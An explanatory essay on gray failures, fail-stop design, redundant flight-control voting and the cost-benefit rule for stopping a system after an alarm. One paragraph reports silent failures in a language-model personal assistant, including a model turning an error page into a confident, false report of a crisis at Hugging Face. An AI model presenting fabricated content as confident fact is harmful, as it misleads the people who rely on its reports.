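A system that tolerates faults can also hide them. In *Gray Failure* (2017), Peng Huang and colleagues described this problem in cloud computing. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, summarises their central idea of "differential observability", in which applications suffer from a fault while the detector that should notice it reports no problem. For example, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) explains that a computer may answer every health check although one of its processor cores is faulty.

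*A model of actors and grey failures* (2022) notes that traditional fault tolerance tends to be ineffective or even counterproductive against grey failures. For example, a spare computer helps little if no check triggers the switch to it.

*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examined 100 cases in which part of a program failed while the rest kept running. In 48 of them, some function got stuck, often while the program still passed routine checks that it was running. Another 15 were silent, with effects such as lost data or wrong results. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours.

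Lou and colleagues also built a tool that generates better checks. It extracts the operations most likely to fail, such as writing to a disk, and repeats simplified versions of them while the program runs. These checks detected 20 of 22 reproduced failures, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds, while the best hand-written detector found 11.

Graceful degradation can cause silent failures. Wu studied 22 incidents in a personal assistant built on language models. In one, a component couldn't find a file and switched to a fallback that did no filtering. It ran that way for five days because nobody read the log message that recorded the switch. In another, an error page ended up in the assistant's input, and a language model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The system's owner noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output,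 while automated tests caught almost none. Wu selected only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a time, so these figures don't show how well the tests worked overall.

### Components that stop

A crash is easier to handle than a gray failure because other components can notice it. In *Fail-Stop Processors*, Schlichting and Schneider (1983) therefore proposed processors that halt after any internal failure, before its effects become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* adds that another processor must be able to detect the halt and read the data that the failed processor stored safely, so that it can take over.

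Ordinary processors don't behave this way, so Schneider builds a close approximation from several of them. To tolerate k failures, k + 1 processors run the same program, and 2k + 1 keep copies of the stored data. The copies change only if all k + 1 processors request the same change, and any disagreement halts the unit. With at most k failures, at least one of the k + 1 is correct, so they can't all request the same wrong change, but with k + 1 failures they could. Schneider notes that no finite amount of hardware removes this kind of limit, so this too is a threshold guarantee.

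Such units simplify the rest of the system. A service that needs one working unit can survive f failures with f + 1 units, whereas agreement despite Byzantine faults generally requires 3f + 1 computers. But each unit contains several processors, so some of the redundancy has only moved inside the units.

Stopping a component can keep the whole system running. Stein explains that an aircraft with a simple majority vote needs five control channels to survive two simultaneous failures, because with four the vote may be two against two. Four are enough if the first faulty channel is shut out before the second fails, because the two working channels can then outvote the faulty one.

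It is hard to decide when a channel has failed. Healthy channels read different sensors, so their outputs never match exactly, and the designer must decide how large a difference to allow. Voting will exclude healthy channels if the limit is too tight and leave a faulty one in control if it is too loose. A design error shared by all the channels produces no difference, which is why the X-29 also had three backup channels with simpler control laws on analogue electronics.

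### Stopping the whole system

Suppose an alarm reports that an assumption has failed. Let K be the loss from stopping, a the probability that the alarm is correct, and H the expected harm from continuing if it is. If continuing after a false alarm does no harm, stopping is better when

K < aH.

A graceful guarantee helps with this decision because it limits the harm from a violation of size ε to at most L(ε). If L(ε) is less than K, the system should continue even if the alarm is certainly correct. If the robot arm can intrude by 5 mm harmlessly but could injure the person near it at 5 cm, it can keep working through small disturbances and stop for large ones.

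The loss from stopping depends mainly on whether the system has a safe state to stop in. A factory arm usually does, but if the controller of an unstable aircraft fails in flight, Stein says, "you eject or you die". Whether a safe state is available can also change from one minute to the next. The Airbus A320 is stable without its control computers, and Stein writes that it can keep cruising and descend with a mechanical backup if they fail. But if they fail just before an automatic landing, the result could be catastrophic. Similarly, a driverless taxi can stop safely at the kerb, but not in the middle of an intersection.

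A stopping rule also needs reliable detection. Suppose a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. Only about 1 alarm in 101 is correct. If each stop costs £500, stopping is worthwhile only if a real failure would cause more than about £50,000 of harm. If the monitor misses a violation, the system can't stop in response, so any protection has to work without an alarm.

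Whether to tolerate a violation also depends on its cause. Error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit and continues, which is sensible because such flips are usually random and the repair restores the original data. A phone that checks the signature on a software update should reject the update if even one bit has changed, because an attacker could have chosen that bit, and one bit may be enough to disable a password check. When an adversary chooses the violation, H has to be the worst harm, not the average harm, that a violation of that size can cause.

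One flipped bit in the memory is a small problem because the hardware can undo it, but the number of bits changed in a program barely predicts the harm. A limit L(ε) is useful only if ε measures something that determines the harm.

| Violation | Is there a safe state? | Can the system detect it? | Might an adversary choose it? | Does size indicate harm? | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
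| Invalid signature on an update | Usually, the old software | Almost always | Yes | No | Reject the update. |
| One flipped bit in memory | Often not, if a program is running | Yes | Rarely | Yes, while it can be corrected | Correct it and continue. |
| Disturbance to a factory arm | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Yes | Continue up to a limit, then stop. |
| Faulty flight-control channel | For the channel, but not the aircraft | Usually, by comparison | Rarely | Not reliably | Shut off the channel and keep flying. |

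An adversary can also exploit a strict stopping rule. Someone who can trigger a factory's alarms can halt production, and someone who corrupts every update can keep a phone on old software with known security holes. The phone should still reject a corrupted update, but it should then try another source and warn its owner.

A system that keeps running after a violation should also report it. Error-correcting memory can log every repair, so operators can replace a module whose error count is rising before it produces errors the hardware can't correct.
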